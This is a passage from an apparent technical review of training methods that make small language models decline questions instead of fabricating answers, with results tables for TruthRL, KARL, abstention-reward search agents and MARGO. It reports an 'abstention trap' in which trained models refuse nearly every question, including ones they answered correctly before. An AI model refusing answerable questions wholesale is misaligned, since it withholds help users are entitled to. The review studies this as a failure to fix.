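Nobody has compared this training with a decomposition check on the same questions, so the comparison here is rough. After TruthRL training, Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory gets about 21% right and 17% wrong, averaged over HotpotQA and MuSiQue. By the earlier estimate, the same model without this training gets 14% right and 9% wrong on Madhwal and colleagues' questions if it declines whenever its direct and decomposed answers disagree. The untrained model was right about equally often in the two experiments, at 22%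 and 20%. Training gives roughly seven more right answers and eight more wrong ones per hundred questions than the check, so neither method is clearly better at preventing fabrication. However, the trained model doesn't need gold sub-questions or a second model to compare answers.

### Why models learn to decline everything

Rewarding a model for declining to answer can fail badly. TruthRL and most of its successors use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of replies to the same question. GRPO calculates how many standard deviations each reply's reward is above or below the group's average, and training makes the above-average replies more likely.

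Suppose that a share q of the replies decline, that the rest are wrong, and that declining earns r while a wrong answer earns 0. The average reward is then rq and the standard deviation is r√(q(1−q)), so the advantage of declining is

$$\frac{r-rq}{r\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

In a group with no right answers, the size of the reward for declining cancels out, so a reward of 0.05 pushes the model towards declining as strongly as a reward of 1. Small models produce many such groups early in training. Gao and colleagues call the result an "abstention trap", in which the model declines everything, so all its rewards are equal and it stops learning.

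The KARL training method checks whether any reply in the group is correct. If one is, declining to answer earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is, declining earns 1. To keep the model from declining too often, the first stage of training rewards only correct answers on half of the questions. When this rule applied to all of the questions, the model stopped declining and never resumed, because there were no abstentions left to reward.

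The next table compares these methods on Llama 3.1 8B, again showing right, wrong and declined answers. The model without fine-tuning was prompted to decline if unsure. The fine-tuned versions were trained on Natural Questions. ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice benchmark.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 71.6 / 27.1 / 1.3 | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 |
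| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 55.4 / 8.7 / 35.9 | 10.3 / 1.9 / 87.8 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 61.4 / 6.3 / 32.3 | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 67.9 / 8.6 / 23.5 | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 |

On Natural Questions, KARL removed 39 wrong answers per hundred questions and added four right ones. No prompting method described so far has matched this on a small model working from memory. KARL gave 7.8 more right answers per hundred than TruthRL but also 5.2 more wrong ones, so TruthRL is still the better choice if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. KARL's gains were smaller on Qwen2.5 7B, where wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 24.2% and right ones rose from 23.0% to 26.3%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for declining reduce wrong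 answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Search agents that can decline

*BAPO* (2026) reports that models trained to search also "almost never admit" ignorance, even when their searches find too little evidence. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Qwen2.5-7B and tested several rewards for declining to answer, reporting percentages averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Some versions were first trained to imitate 5,000 successful searches by gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model.

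| Starting point | Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 49.3 | 49.0 | 1.7 |
| Untrained | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Untrained | Set for each question | 45.9 | 29.5 | 24.6 |
| After imitation | None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| After imitation | 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| After imitation | 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 |
| After imitation | Set for each question | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

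The 99.9% in the second row is the most extreme case of the trap. After imitation, the model gets enough questions right to avoid the trap, and a fixed reward works as a threshold. If the reward for declining is 0.2, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 20%.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues' own method bases the reward for declining to answer a question on how often the model already gets it right. If the model is right a fraction p of the time, declining earns 1 − p^γ, where γ controls how strongly training encourages answers. At γ = 0.2, declining earns about 0.45 on a question the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. The method lowers this reward if the model starts to decline more often than expected.

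Compared with a fixed reward of 0.2, this method gave about as many wrong answers but kept four more right ones per hundred questions. Compared with no reward, it removed almost 16 wrong answers and lost about two right ones. With γ raised to 1, its advantage over fixed rewards nearly disappeared. The paper reports no prompt-only baseline, so it is unclear how much better the agent is than the same model with a decomposition prompt and a search tool.

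### Keeping reasoning that helps

Another approach is to train a model not to abandon a right answer when it reasons. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked who administers Christmas Island. The model correctly said Australia when it answered directly, but with reasoning on, it confused the island with British territories and said the United Kingdom. On TriviaQA, reasoning corrected Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to 11.7% of the questions but made its right answers wrong on 7.5%.

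MARGO puts six replies with reasoning and two without in each GRPO group. If the direct replies are right and the reasoned ones are wrong, the reasoned ones score below the group's average, so training makes them less likely. Across six sets of factual questions, this raised Qwen3-8B's mean accuracy from 27.6% to 29.6%, and Qwen3-4B's from 22.8% to 25.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions reached 27.9% and 23.3%. Supervised fine-tuning to teach the models when to reason did worse than having them always reason.

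These gains are small, and they depend on the choice of training questions. The training set contained only questions on which the two modes differed clearly, and when Wang, Zheng and colleagues used random questions with Qwen3-4B, most of the gain disappeared. MARGO improves accuracy, but its reward treats declining to answer as a wrong answer, and the published scores don't show whether it makes the models more or less willing to admit they don't know.

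### The costs of training

A decomposition prompt needs no labelled data, but each answer uses several times as many tokens. Fine-tuning requires most of the work up front. Gao and colleagues used 19,200 labelled questions and a 70-billion-parameter judge, and Zhang, Fan and colleagues used 16 high-end graphics processors. Few people who run small models at home could train one this way, though they can download one that someone else has trained.

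The result of training can be hard to predict. Zhang, Fan and colleagues replaced 30% of the training questions with unanswerable ones and gave no reward for declining. The model that started untrained declined 52% of the test questions, while the one that had first imitated searches declined only 2%.

Training on one kind of question can also harm performance on others. In Jin and colleagues' tests, supervised fine-tuning on data that included Natural Questions more than doubled the score on that benchmark but lowered the score on TriviaQA, which was not in the training data. R-Tuning made Llama decline to answer 88% of the ARC-Challenge questions, most of which it had got right before training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, Gao and colleagues found that TruthRL's reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL lowered it only to 62.5%.

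Training data usually includes facts the model never stored, and learning to state them may teach it to answer whether or not it knows. Wei, Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning reinforces hallucination where a model is uncertain, and their own comparison fits this. They identified the training questions that a model failed in all 256 attempts. Llama got 75% of test questions wrong from memory, averaged over four benchmarks, when trained on the reference answers to these questions, and 34% when trained to answer them with "I don't know". But the second version also learned to decline, so the gap overstates the harm from the unknown facts alone.

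Imitating a stronger model has a similar risk. Sengupta and Wang cite a 2024 finding that small models trained on a larger model's reasoning pick up its style but not its factual accuracy. Barati and colleagues gained little from imitation even with the facts supplied. Reasoning written by Llama 3.1 70B raised their trained 8-billion-parameter model's HotpotQA score from 74.0% to 74.2%, while reasoning written by the 8-billion-parameter model itself lowered it to 73.0%. Imitation worked better for searching, raising the accuracy of an agent built by Zhang, Fan and colleagues from 49.3% to 55.2%. The small model had to learn only how to search, since Wikipedia supplied the facts.
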